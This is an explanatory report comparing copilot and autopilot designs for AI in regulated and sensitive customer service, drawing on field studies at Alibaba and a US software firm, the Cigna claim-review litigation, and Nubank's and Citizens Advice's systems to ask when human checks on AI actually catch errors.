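# Copilot and Autopilot Designs for AI in Regulated and Sensitive Customer Service

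## What copilot and autopilot designs are

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in customer service in two broad ways. In a copilot design, AI drafts, searches, summarises or warns, and a member of staff decides what to tell the customer and what to do with the account. In an autopilot design, AI talks to the customer and completes the task, and staff step in only if something in the contact triggers a handover. Most current systems of both kinds run on large language models, programs that can read a request, write or speak a reply and operate other software. The choice of design matters little when a customer wants to track a parcel, but it matters a good deal for banks, insurers, hospitals, energy suppliers and benefit offices, where a wrong or clumsy answer may break the law or leave somebody without money.

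When a widow contacts her husband's bank to report his death, much of what the bank must do is fixed in advance. Under the procedure in Bank of Ireland's *What you can expect after you notify us*, for example, the bank searches its systems for everything in his name, blocks the accounts and debit card that were his alone, and stops the standing orders and direct debits from those accounts. A joint account usually carries on as before. His credit card stops working, and so does any extra card a relative held on the same account.

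With a copilot, a human adviser takes a widow's call to her bank. Software transcribes the call, detects that she has mentioned a death, and shows him the bereavement procedure beside a list of the accounts. He says he is sorry and asks a few questions. He sees from the list that the electricity bill is paid from her husband's own account, and she mentions that she buys groceries with an additional card on her husband's credit card account. He tells her which payments will stop and what to set up first. He then approves the account block that the AI has prepared, and the AI writes up the call.

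With an autopilot, she messages the bank through its app at two in the morning and gets an answer at once. The AI offers condolences, checks her identity, finds the same accounts, applies the same rules and sends her a summary. The summary warns her that her card will stop working only if the people who built the system thought about extra cardholders. Otherwise, she finds out when a shop declines it. An adviser might also forget the card, but in the copilot version someone at the bank has both the chance and the responsibility to notice the problem before the card stops working.

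Wells Fargo, a large US bank, already uses AI and process automation to help settle dead customers' affairs, and has reported a big jump in customer recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *Wells Fargo bank turns to AI to help families settle estates*.

### Five steps, each with its own mode

In both versions of the widow's contact, the bank has to understand the request, find the rule and the facts, decide what to do, tell the customer, and act on the account. A mode is the division of work between AI and staff. A firm can choose one mode for a whole contact or a different one for each of these five steps.

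A person can make a decision and leave AI to carry it out. At the cosmetics company L'Oréal, an adviser issuing a discount code used to click through about 15 screens over ten minutes. Now the adviser types a prompt and AI issues the code, as PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) describes. An insurer could do the reverse by having software set the size of a payment and a claims handler phone the family. A firm can also split the decision itself and let AI approve a request but allow only a person to refuse it (grant-only authority).

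The effect of a mistake also depends on the step where it happens. Suppose a customer says "I've lost my husband's card" and the system registers a death. Even if it then follows the right procedure for a death and sends a polite message, the bank will have blocked a living man's account. Finding the wrong rule does no harm while the response is still a draft, but once the firm has told the customer something wrong or stopped a payment, it has to repair the damage.

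### The range of modes

Between a contact that staff handle alone and one that no person can enter, there are at least four intermediate arrangements.

| Mode | Who decides | Who speaks to the customer | Who answers for a mistake inside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | The adviser | The adviser | The adviser |
| Copilot | The adviser, with AI's searches, drafts and warnings at hand | The adviser | The adviser |
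| Draft and approve | AI proposes; a member of staff approves, edits or rejects | AI writes; the approver releases the words | The approver |
| Supervised autopilot | AI, unless a named member of staff takes over | AI, or the supervisor after a takeover | The named supervisor |
| Autopilot with escalation | AI, until the case goes to a person | AI, then the person | The manager of the AI service; after the transfer, whoever took the case |
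| Autopilot with no way to a person | AI | AI | The manager of the AI service |

In every row of the table, the firm is responsible to the customer (last column). The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The rows differ in whether a particular person owns the contact, meaning that he or she is responsible for its outcome from the first message until the matter is settled.

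Draft and approve is still a copilot design, because a person has the final say. How much that person actually decides depends on their working conditions. An approver who opens the file and reads the customer's message is making the decision, but one who clears two hundred drafts an hour is mostly watching AI make it. *The Mills Review* (2026), a review of AI that Sheldon Mills led for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator of financial firms, makes the general point that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information or rely too readily on what the model produces. The law has its own tests for whether a person's involvement counts.

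The line between supervised autopilot and autopilot with escalation is also blurred. A supervisor watching one conversation can step in before a bad sentence does harm, but a supervisor watching thirty learns of trouble when an alarm goes off, so the firm is in practice running an autopilot with escalation. Escalation is the decision that a person must take over from AI, and the handover is the transfer itself. For example, EMARKETER reports that the assistant in the British bank Lloyds' app can connect customers to live staff when necessary.

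A firm can end up in the bottom row without choosing it. CXM's *US Bank App AI Assistants Handle Simple Jobs but Leave Customers Stuck*, which covers a study of American banking apps, describes customers with a disputed charge or suspected fraud who go around in circles in self-service menus and cannot reach a person. Such a bank may well have an escalation process, but for customers who cannot reach it, the service is autopilot with no way out.

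### Where graded automation comes from

Engineers were grading levels of automation decades before chatbots. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles to the levels the car industry uses for self-driving. In the classic paper on the subject, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens sought an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far.

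They separated four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. A designer can set each one at its own level. For decisions, the scale runs as follows:

- At level 1 the computer gives no help.
- At level 2 it lists all the options, at 3 it narrows them to a few, and at 4 it suggests one.
- At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
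- At level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts.
- At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human; at 8 it informs the human only on request, and at 9 only if it decides to.
- At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

The service modes fit this scale reasonably well. A copilot works at levels 2 to 4, and draft and approve is level 5. Supervised autopilot lies around levels 6 and 7, though in a live chat staff may have only a few seconds to veto. Autopilot with escalation looks uncomfortably like level 9 when the AI judges whether a case needs a person, because staff hear about a problem only if the software has recognised it.

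Parasuraman and colleagues also held that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, an adviser who reads AI summaries all day does a different job from one who reads files. The researchers therefore asked designers to consider the operator first (workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill), then the machine's reliability and how serious a bad outcome would be.

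But their model has only an operator and a machine, while a service contact involves more people. The customer has feelings, so telling her something has consequences of its own. A contact therefore needs five steps instead of the model's four functions, with carrying out a decision split into telling the customer and acting on the account. The firm also has legal duties when it tells her something, including what it must say and when. Someone outside the conversation may be harmed too. In the bank's case, this could be a relative with an extra card or a living customer whom somebody has falsely reported dead.

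Newer scales do not fully close the gap. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The user is whoever made the request, which in an autopilot contact is the customer. She did not choose the mode and cannot see the bank's systems. Her "yes, go ahead" is a kind of approval, but she cannot check whether the bank has followed its own rules.

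### What makes a service regulated or sensitive

A contact is regulated when law or a regulator's rules prescribe how the firm must handle it, as well as the result. For example, under Regulation E, the US federal rules on electronic payments, if a customer reports an error by phone and the bank wants written confirmation, it must say so during the call and give the address for sending it. A bank that forgets to give the address has not followed the required procedure, even if it files the dispute correctly.

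*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 simulated tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and graded the result and the procedure separately. The models reached the right result in 69% of 840 runs, but they reached it while following the required procedure in only 13.8%. In banking the two figures were 94% and 5.7%, so a bank that checked only whether a customer's dispute was on file would have thought the system almost always worked.

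A run failed if it missed even one item, however minor. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed the rules, and a language model did part of the grading. On the runs used to tune that grader, a human reviewer agreed with about 95% of its fail verdicts, so harsh grading by the model is unlikely to explain much of the gap. Yu and colleagues didn't test human advisers, so their results don't show whether people would follow the procedures better. They also didn't test the newest models. OpenAI's best entry was GPT-5.4, and the later GPT-6 Astra was used only as a second grader.

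Sensitivity is a separate property. A contact is sensitive when the way it is handled can hurt someone through distress, exposure of private facts or a delay the person cannot afford. In 2025 the FCA published findings on how UK banks treated bereaved customers and people acting under a power of attorney. In some cases staff did not acknowledge that a caller was plainly upset. Customers had to repeat their story to one employee after another, some cases got lost in the bank's systems, and some families went for long periods without access to money for essential bills. People caused or permitted all of these failures, and some of the same banks used AI to analyse calls and flag signs of vulnerability that the adviser had missed. A vulnerable customer is someone whose personal circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm if a firm does not take care. Having a person handle a contact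 therefore does not guarantee that the customer is safe.

A service can be regulated, sensitive or both. Moving a customer to a new phone tariff involves compulsory disclosures but upsets almost nobody. Sending funeral flowers to the wrong church is awful for the family, though it breaks few rules specific to florists. A bank's bereavement service is both regulated and sensitive. UK banks are also subject to the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, including vulnerable ones, so a bank that completes every step of its procedure may still fall short.

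### Why the label does not settle the mode

Firms call these systems "copilots", "assistants" and "agents", but the names don't reliably show whether a person or the software decides. Feng and colleagues think "copilot" suits their lowest level, where the user stays in charge and the software acts only on request, but vendors don't have to use it that way. For example, a "copilot" that sends its reply unless the adviser stops it within ten seconds is a supervised autopilot, while an "agent" that cannot send anything without approval is a draft-and-approve system.

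Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a system's ability does not determine whether it is a copilot or an autopilot. A crude system that runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy than a very capable one that must consult someone before every action. Mills finds old rules-based workflows labelled "agentic" even though they make almost no decisions. His own review is also inconsistent in how it uses the five roles it borrows from Feng and colleagues. In its executive summary, the human decides at the "consultant" stage, but in a diagram a few pages later, AI leads and the human gives guidance.

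Mills offers a better test than the name: what the system may do, how much it decides for itself, and where a human must approve. Asking these questions about each of the five steps will usually identify the mode. Firms also need the answers to be honest with customers, since the CMA warns them against overstating AI's role in a service and tells them to disclose it where dealing with AI might affect a customer's decisions.

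### What service AI can do at the end of 2026

AI can now hold a spoken or written conversation, look up records, and complete routine requests such as refunds without staff. At the US phone company T-Mobile, voice AI answers about half of customer service calls and AI handles more than 200,000 conversations a day, while staff concentrate on complex or emotional cases, according to a company director's talk reported in *‘There Were a Lot of Naysayers’* (Shibu, 2026). In a survey by Salesforce, which sells such systems, 66% of service organisations used AI agents, up from 39% in 2025, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *Mais de 65% das empresas já usam agentes de IA no atendimento*. Financial firms have been more cautious. Mills found that more than half of those surveyed were piloting or using agents, mostly with limited scope and under human oversight.

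AI customer service agents are less reliable than they are fluent. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) ran eleven voice agents through the same 100 banking scenarios about three times each, and one agent's completion rate varied by 17 percentage points between runs. *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (2026), itself a vendor's compilation, puts the median resolution rate for simple first-line contacts near 41%, compared with the 67–90% of contacts that vendors advertise. It also notes that some firms count customers who gave up as successes. In the American study that CXM covers, people who used their bank's assistant were more satisfied than those who didn't, except when they brought it a problem such as a disputed charge or fraud.

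## How a copilot works and whether staff catch its mistakes

The case for a copilot is that an adviser reads the AI's draft before the customer sees it. This protects the customer only if the adviser notices when a draft is wrong and has the time and authority to change it. Large field studies have measured how copilots affect speed and customer ratings. There is much less evidence on how many mistakes advisers catch, and some of it is discouraging.

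### From the customer's message to the reply

Taobao, the shopping platform of the Chinese company Alibaba, has used a fairly simple copilot for refunds, exchanges, repairs and shipping fees. The customer first meets a chatbot. If the chatbot can't resolve the problem, a human adviser takes over in the same chat window, and a second AI system gives the adviser two lines of text that the customer cannot see. The first is a diagnosis, for example that the customer wants to know what has happened to an exchange. The second proposes a solution, such as speeding the exchange up. The adviser can send the text with one click, copy and edit it first, or ignore it and type something else.

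Of the five steps in a service contact, the AI helps with understanding the request and proposes a decision. The adviser handles the other three, which are getting any approval needed from the seller or another system, carrying out the solution and checking that the customer's problem is solved.

Other copilots work throughout the conversation. One, at a large US business software firm, suggested replies to advisers and linked to the firm's technical documents. Its developers trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and gave extra weight to chats by the best advisers. When the system had too little training data on a topic, it offered nothing and the adviser answered alone.

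AI saves no time on simple queries that staff can already answer correctly from memory, according to *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), the digital agency dxw's account of its work with England's Department for Education. Staff may also have to reword a query before the AI can interpret it.

### What two field studies measured

In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave the Taobao copilot to 2,895 of 5,940 advisers who had been in the job for less than a year. The experiment ran for four weeks in January and February 2024 and covered about 2.56 million chats. Access to the copilot cut the time needed to identify the customer's issue by 8.2%, or about three seconds, and the length of the whole chat by 1.1%, or about six seconds out of nearly eight minutes. Ratings rose by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. About 38%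 of customers came back with the same problem within three days, whether or not their adviser had the copilot.

Those are the effects of having the copilot, and advisers used its text in only 21.5% of chats. Comparing the advisers who used it a lot with those who didn't would be misleading, because weaker advisers used it more. Ni and colleagues therefore worked out the effect of actual use from the random assignment. Access raised the share of chats in which an adviser used the AI's text by 25.4 percentage points on an average day. If access matters only because it leads to use, dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of going from no use to use in every chat:

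8.2% ÷ 0.254 ≈ 32.3%

By the same method, full use shortens the whole chat by 4.2% and raises ratings by 0.184 points, but still has no effect on repeat contacts. The assumption behind the division looks reasonable, since the researchers found no clear change among advisers who had the copilot but never used it. Full use was rare, though, as only 6.2% of the advisers with access used the AI's text in every chat.

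Ni and colleagues attribute the flat repeat-contact rate to Alibaba's procedures, which fixed what advisers could offer and which the copilot didn't change. A customer who isn't entitled to a refund may get a quicker, more pleasant refusal but still write in again.

The averages also hide large differences between advisers. Ni and colleagues ranked them by their customer ratings before the experiment and estimated the effects for each fifth:

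| Advisers, by earlier ratings | Chats in which they used the AI's text | Effect of access on ratings | Effect of full use on ratings | Effect of full use on repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | +0.81 | +2.14 | No clear effect |
| Second fifth | 25.3% | +0.19 | +0.64 | No clear effect |
| Middle fifth | 21.9% | +0.08 | +0.32 | No clear effect |
| Fourth fifth | 18.0% | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
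| Top fifth | 18.3% | −0.28 | −1.51 | +4.1 percentage points |

A fall of one and a half points on a five-point scale would be severe for a good adviser, but the figures for both the top and bottom fifths need caution. When advisers are ranked by last month's ratings, some at the bottom were unlucky and some at the top were lucky, so their ratings will move back toward the average even without a copilot. Comparing each fifth with advisers of the same rank who had no copilot would remove this effect. The published tables list adjustments for each adviser, each day and a few changing conditions, such as how many chats the adviser had open at once the day before, but no separate trend for each fifth. Some of the gain at the bottom and the loss at the top may therefore have happened without the copilot. The "top performers" were also the best of a group with under a year's experience.

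Still, the best advisers did worse on other measures as well as ratings. With full use of the copilot, they took 8.6% longer to respond, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. Taobao's advisers handle two or three chats at once, and Ni and colleagues think the copilot led the best of them to spend more time on their other chats. The researchers doubt that blind trust was the cause, because these advisers used the AI's text less than half as often as the weakest ones did.

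*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied the copilot at the US software firm, using data on 5,172 advisers, 1,636 of whom got access to it. Chats there lasted about 40 minutes and required advisers to investigate the customer's problem. Advisers with the copilot resolved 15% more issues per hour, mainly because they finished each chat faster and handled more chats at once. The share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average.

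With the copilot, the least skilled fifth of advisers resolved 36% more issues per hour. New advisers with two months' experience and a copilot did as well as advisers with more than six months' experience and no copilot. The most skilled advisers did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell slightly. Managers decided who got the copilot first, so the study is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for the kind of drift that may have affected the Alibaba figures and found no strong sign of it, so the small loss of quality among the best advisers is probably real.

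The gains also depended on how common the problem was. The copilot shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, such as payroll and account access, by 14% on moderately rare ones, and by 11% on the rarest. Advisers already knew the answers to common questions, and the AI had few past chats to learn from for the rarest ones.

Both copilots are old. The software firm's ran on GPT-3 and went live mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Alibaba built its copilot in 2023 on its Qwen models and has since tested a supervised autopilot. Current models write better drafts, so the gains measured in these studies are a poor guide to what a new copilot would save. The findings about how people treat the drafts may stay valid for longer, because people have changed less than the software.

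### Whether advisers notice a wrong draft

Neither study had a comparison group of customers whom AI answered on its own, so neither can show how much difference the adviser's check made. Ni and colleagues do offer a clue by comparing the issue in the AI's suggestion with the issue the adviser recorded at the end of the chat. Advisers used the AI's text in 22.8% of chats where the two matched and 19.1% of chats where they didn't, so they were only slightly less likely to use a draft that was apparently about the wrong issue.

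The measure is rough because the researchers sorted the suggestions by keyword and counted many vague ones, such as a general offer of help, as mismatches. But other figures are consistent with the finding. Advisers took six to eight seconds on average to accept or reject a suggestion, and they sent about four in five of the drafts they used without editing them.

Staff can read two lines about a parcel in six seconds, and if the diagnosis is wrong, the customer will soon object. Finding out whether a customer who has died shared their credit card account with a second cardholder takes longer.

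Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In one form, a person acts on a wrong suggestion; for example, an adviser might register a death because the software misheard "I've lost my husband's card". In the other, a person fails to act because the software gave no warning. An adviser who used to ask widows about extra cardholders may stop asking if the screen normally lists them, and so miss someone when the list is incomplete. This second form is harder to detect because there is no wrong suggestion to find afterwards.

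Better AI can make the problem worse. Ni and colleagues cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters often put in less effort as their AI tools improved, which he called "falling asleep at the wheel". Mistakes are also easier to miss when they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. An adviser who sees one bad draft a week is in much the same position as the second group, though reading a draft is a different task from searching a picture.

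Advisers say time pressure also makes them more likely to follow the AI. In a survey of 834 Alibaba advisers after the experiment, 67% said they tended to follow it at peak times, 52% in complex cases that required a look at the customer's history, and only 28% in simple cases. The chat logs don't quite support the answer about peak times, since advisers used the AI slightly less when they had more chats open. The answer about complex cases is still worrying, because those are the cases where a draft most needs a careful reader.

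People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, so a check helps only if it corrects more errors than it adds. Suppose AI writes 1,000 drafts and 50 are wrong. An adviser who corrects 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 2% of the right ones leaves 20 old errors and adds 19 new ones, for a total of 39 instead of 50. If a newer model gets only 10 drafts wrong, the same adviser leaves 4 errors and adds about 20, for a total of about 24, and customers would have been better off without the check.

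Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found roughly this pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the best-known survey of the research. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone when that partner was the AI, and better when it was the person. They also did worse at making decisions than at creating content, which suggests that a copilot is safer for writing replies than for judging claims.

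The experiments in that survey predate today's models, so it is more useful as history than as a measure of current copilots. It also used a demanding standard for success. People with AI still did better than people without it, which may be the comparison that matters for a bank that now uses staff alone. Later findings are mixed. Ni and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which people gave too much weight to algorithms' predictions, and another in which people did better by combining an algorithm's advice with their own experience.

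#### Loss of skill

An adviser can catch a mistake only by knowing or finding out the right answer. If advisers lose that knowledge through years of accepting drafts, the check becomes weaker even though the procedure looks the same.

Outages of the software firm's copilot, lasting from a few minutes to a few hours, gave Brynjolfsson and colleagues an accidental test of this. During the outages, advisers who had used the copilot for some months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, and the advantage grew with experience. They seem to have learned from its suggestions. Advisers who had mostly ignored the AI showed no such gain.

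That is good news, but the evidence covers only months. The researchers could measure only how long the outage chats took, and a quick answer may be wrong. They also found that the best advisers followed more of the AI's suggestions over time, even though the quality of their chats had slipped slightly. The researchers worry that future models will have fewer of these advisers' original answers to learn from.

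dxw points out that users have to be able to recognise inaccurate answers. New staff gain the most from the AI's help, but they are also the least likely to know when it is wrong. A firm that saves money by using copilots to hire less experienced staff therefore weakens its safeguard against the AI's mistakes.

#### Why rules requiring a human check fail

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the policies have two faults. First, people mostly cannot provide the oversight required, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed system, because a person seems to be there to catch its errors. That person can then be blamed when something goes wrong.

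Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. He was writing about government, where people usually can't go elsewhere, but a bereaved family with a frozen account has little choice either. One objection is that his standard would block systems that make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist. This objection is fair where a firm has measured both error rates, but few firms have.

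### The Cigna claim reviews

The US health insurer Cigna is the standard example of a human check that may have existed in name only. Its draft-and-approve system, PxDx, compares the procedure on a medical claim with the patient's diagnosis. The system speeds up approval if the two fit Cigna's coverage policy, and otherwise sends the claim to one of the company's doctors, known as medical directors, who can sign off a refusal.

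In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports about 300,000 refusals in two months and repeats an allegation that one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a single month. If all three figures were right, the doctors would have spent a total of 100 hours reviewing the 300,000 claims, and the director would have spent 20 hours on the 60,000.

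Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and the article misleading in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side sums up its case. It argues that its doctors could work efficiently because they relied on coverage policies that already reflected the medical evidence. It says they looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the policy and other basic information, and could reverse a refusal on appeal if new information justified it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

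That defence is partly reasonable. If a policy plainly excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, ten minutes of a doctor's time won't change the answer. But a doctor who looks only at the codes and the policy is repeating a comparison the software has already made. The doctor can catch a software fault this way, but can't catch a wrong code from the patient's clinic, or a medical reason the code doesn't capture, without checking information the software didn't use.

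No court has yet decided whether the allegations against Cigna are true. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the patients' claims for the benefits themselves because they hadn't identified plan terms covering the treatments. He let other claims go ahead, including one that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members. Under their plans, a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it met this condition because doctors used the system. Drozd held that the plan's plain language does not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He was ruling on whether the allegations, if true, would amount to a breach. A refusal may therefore be correct under the policy and still be unlawful because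 of how the insurer reached it. The EU's highest court faced a related question about credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that in October, Cigna members suing over an automated denial tool asked a California federal court to let them represent a class of 3 million people. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents by August 2026, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which also gives a trial date of 30 November 2027 and mentions a parallel case in Connecticut.

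Reviewers who have time to disagree with the AI may still have good reason not to. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter that campaigns against insurers' practices, describes internal documents from naviHealth, a unit of the insurer UnitedHealth. The documents reportedly set a target of keeping patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted, and staff who missed it risked discipline. Under such a target, employees could put themselves at risk by correcting the algorithm's mistakes.

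### Caddy, a copilot with a second person

Citizens Advice is a British charity that gives free advice on matters such as debt, benefits and housing. Its branch in Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford helped develop an AI tool called Caddy with the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a UK government team. An adviser can ask Caddy a client's question, but a supervisor sees the answer before the adviser does.

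According to Stanford Law School, Caddy searches only trusted sources, such as the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, and drafts a response with links. The supervisor can edit the draft, then approves or rejects it with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The adviser uses the answer to help the client only after the supervisor approves it. Two people therefore see an answer before it reaches the client. The supervisor, who knows the subject, is more likely to catch an error about benefit rules, while the adviser, who knows the client, is more likely to catch advice that is correct but useless to that particular family.

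An i.AI official said that 80% of Caddy's responses in early trials were good enough to pass to advisers without revision, according to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*. Six local Citizens Advice offices had used the tool by then, and i.AI planned to pilot it in several government departments.

An 80% approval rate could mean either that four drafts in five were right or that supervisors let some wrong ones through. The other 20% is more informative, because it suggests that supervisors did find things to change. Without them, up to one answer in five would have reached an adviser in a form that a more experienced colleague thought not good enough, which is a large share for debt or housing advice.

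According to SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025), a Scottish charity federation's report of a talk on the tool, Caddy should help teams answer clients faster, build advisers' confidence and reduce the demands on supervisors. The last aim is in tension with the safeguard of having supervisors check drafts, because checking takes time. Approving a draft with its sources attached is quicker than answering a question from scratch, so supervisors can save time and still check properly. But if Caddy makes asking so easy that advisers send three times as many questions, supervisors may end up with more work than before and less time for each answer.

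### How to make the check real

A firm can design for better checking, although the evidence for most measures comes from laboratories or from other kinds of work.

**Planted errors.** The most direct way to learn whether advisers catch mistakes is to slip in drafts with known errors and count how many they stop. Airport security software does something similar by adding images of imaginary weapons to X-rays of real bags. The system must keep any planted draft that an adviser approves from reaching customers. Planting errors also makes them less rare, and Wolfe and colleagues' results suggest that this alone should help people notice them. A firm needs a fair number of tests before it can trust the score. If a team stops 40 of 50 planted errors, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 89%. The errors should include omissions, such as a missing cardholder, as well as false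 statements. Ni and colleagues' experiment had no planted errors, so it offers only a clue about the catch rate.

**Deciding before seeing the AI's version.** The adviser can record a diagnosis or decision before seeing the AI's version, then take a second look if the two differ. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept AI's advice, in an experiment with 199 participants. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations from the AI did. Participants liked the most effective methods least, so a firm should expect complaints and workarounds. Deciding first would use up most of the time a copilot saves on a simple request, since Alibaba's copilot saved only three seconds in identifying the issue. It makes more sense for decisions that are hard to undo, such as blocking an account or refusing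 a claim, and the AI can still write the letter.

Staff need enough time to review each suggestion. A firm can time a few careful reviews, including opening the customer's file, and set workloads to match. If a proper review takes two minutes, nobody can do more than 30 an hour. Approvals much faster than the measured time are a warning sign, but slower approvals may be no more careful. On the raw averages, Alibaba's lowest-rated advisers spent longer on each suggestion than the highest-rated ones (7.7 seconds against 6.4) and still accepted more than twice as many. A compulsory pause would therefore do little if the adviser spends it in another chat. Limiting the number of open chats may do more. Ni and colleagues cite earlier research in which handling several online chats at once lengthened delays and left more problems unsolved.

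**Freedom to disagree.** Giving reviewers time to check the AI's output helps little if they are penalized for overruling it. Firms should not set targets for how often staff agree with the AI, or count time spent on justified corrections against an adviser's speed. The naviHealth allegations illustrate the danger, but they don't show how much removing an agreement target would improve decisions.

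**Edit rates.** Most copilots can record how often staff send a draft as written, change it or discard it. These records cost almost nothing to collect but are easy to misread. During the Alibaba experiment, advisers sent more and more drafts unedited, while the share they edited stayed about the same. They may have learned that the drafts were good, or they may have stopped reading them closely. To tell which, a firm needs an expert to judge a sample of drafts without knowing what the adviser did with them, and then has to compare how often advisers accepted the right and the wrong ones. If advisers accept 90% of the good drafts and 85% of the bad ones, their review barely separates good from bad. At Alibaba the gap, on Ni and colleagues' rough measure, was less than four percentage points.

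## How an autopilot works and when a person takes over

With an autopilot, nobody at the firm reads a reply before the customer does. The firm can limit which contacts the AI takes and what it may do in them, and can have a person take over when something goes wrong. An experiment with Alibaba's supervised autopilot suggests that takeovers work well when the AI gets a request it can't handle, but badly once the customer is angry.

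### A contact from start to finish

An autopilot starts by checking whether it should take the contact. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked on Taobao in 2024. If the platform's simple chatbot couldn't solve a problem, software sorted the chat by type, sending standard problems to the AI and everything else to an adviser. Such a check depends on what the customer says first. A widow who first asks how to cancel a card looks like any other customer cancelling one, so the system has to keep checking as the conversation goes on.

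The AI then follows a procedure. At Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with more than 100 million users, one AI agent handles cards that haven't arrived. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* that the bank turned its staff's written procedures into ordered steps. The agent looks up the delivery, compares it with the expected date, asks about the address (for example, whether the building has a concierge) and offers a new card if nothing else helps.

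The AI has three tools for this job, which read the customer's profile, check the delivery and order a replacement. The bank designs its tools so that using one twice has the same effect as using it once, because a language model that gets no clear response may try again, and the customer shouldn't end up with two new cards. The AI may confirm an action only after the tool reports success, and the system logs every tool use.

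The first version of Nubank's AI could only search help articles or transfer the customer. Later versions could also look up a card's delivery, detect frustration and reissue the card themselves. Customer satisfaction rose by 37 points on a scale from −100 to 100, and the share of contacts that needed no staff rose by 29 percentage points. The bank made several changes along the way, so these gains can't be attributed to any one of them, but an autopilot seems to work poorly if it can talk to customers but can't act on their requests.

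After each message from the customer, the AI has to answer, ask a question or hand over to a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model makes this choice, but ordinary program code counts its questions and limits how many it can ask. Reviewers judged about 90% of this system's live sessions correct, compared with 79% for an older system that only searched help articles and wrote an answer. About one session in ten still had an error that no adviser had a chance to stop.

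Separate software can monitor the conversation for problems. Alibaba used one monitor to detect frustration and another to detect requests that had moved beyond what the AI could handle. Wang and colleagues reproduce a chat with a customer who had paid 653 for an order and been refunded only 598. The AI followed its procedure, correctly found that the refund had gone through, and told the customer there was no issue. An adviser took over, found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid back the missing 55.

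### Limits on what the AI may do

**Reading rights** determine which records the AI can open. Nubank's tools return only the fields the AI needs, which keeps irrelevant details from affecting the model's answers and limits how much private information it could reveal by mistake. Checking a customer's identity doesn't establish which records she may see. For example, a widow can prove who she is and still have no right yet to see the details of her husband's own account.

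**Spending caps** limit what the AI can give away. A cap of £50 per refund isn't enough, because a customer can ask for five refunds of £40. The firm also needs a cap per customer and a daily cap for the whole system, in case a software fault or a fraudster's trick makes the AI approve everything. Program code should enforce these limits, because a language model usually, but not always, follows a written instruction not to exceed £50.

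Some decisions may need a person regardless of the amount. For example, Nubank's AI makes no irrevocable decisions about credit, debts or credit limits, and customers can contest the outcome.

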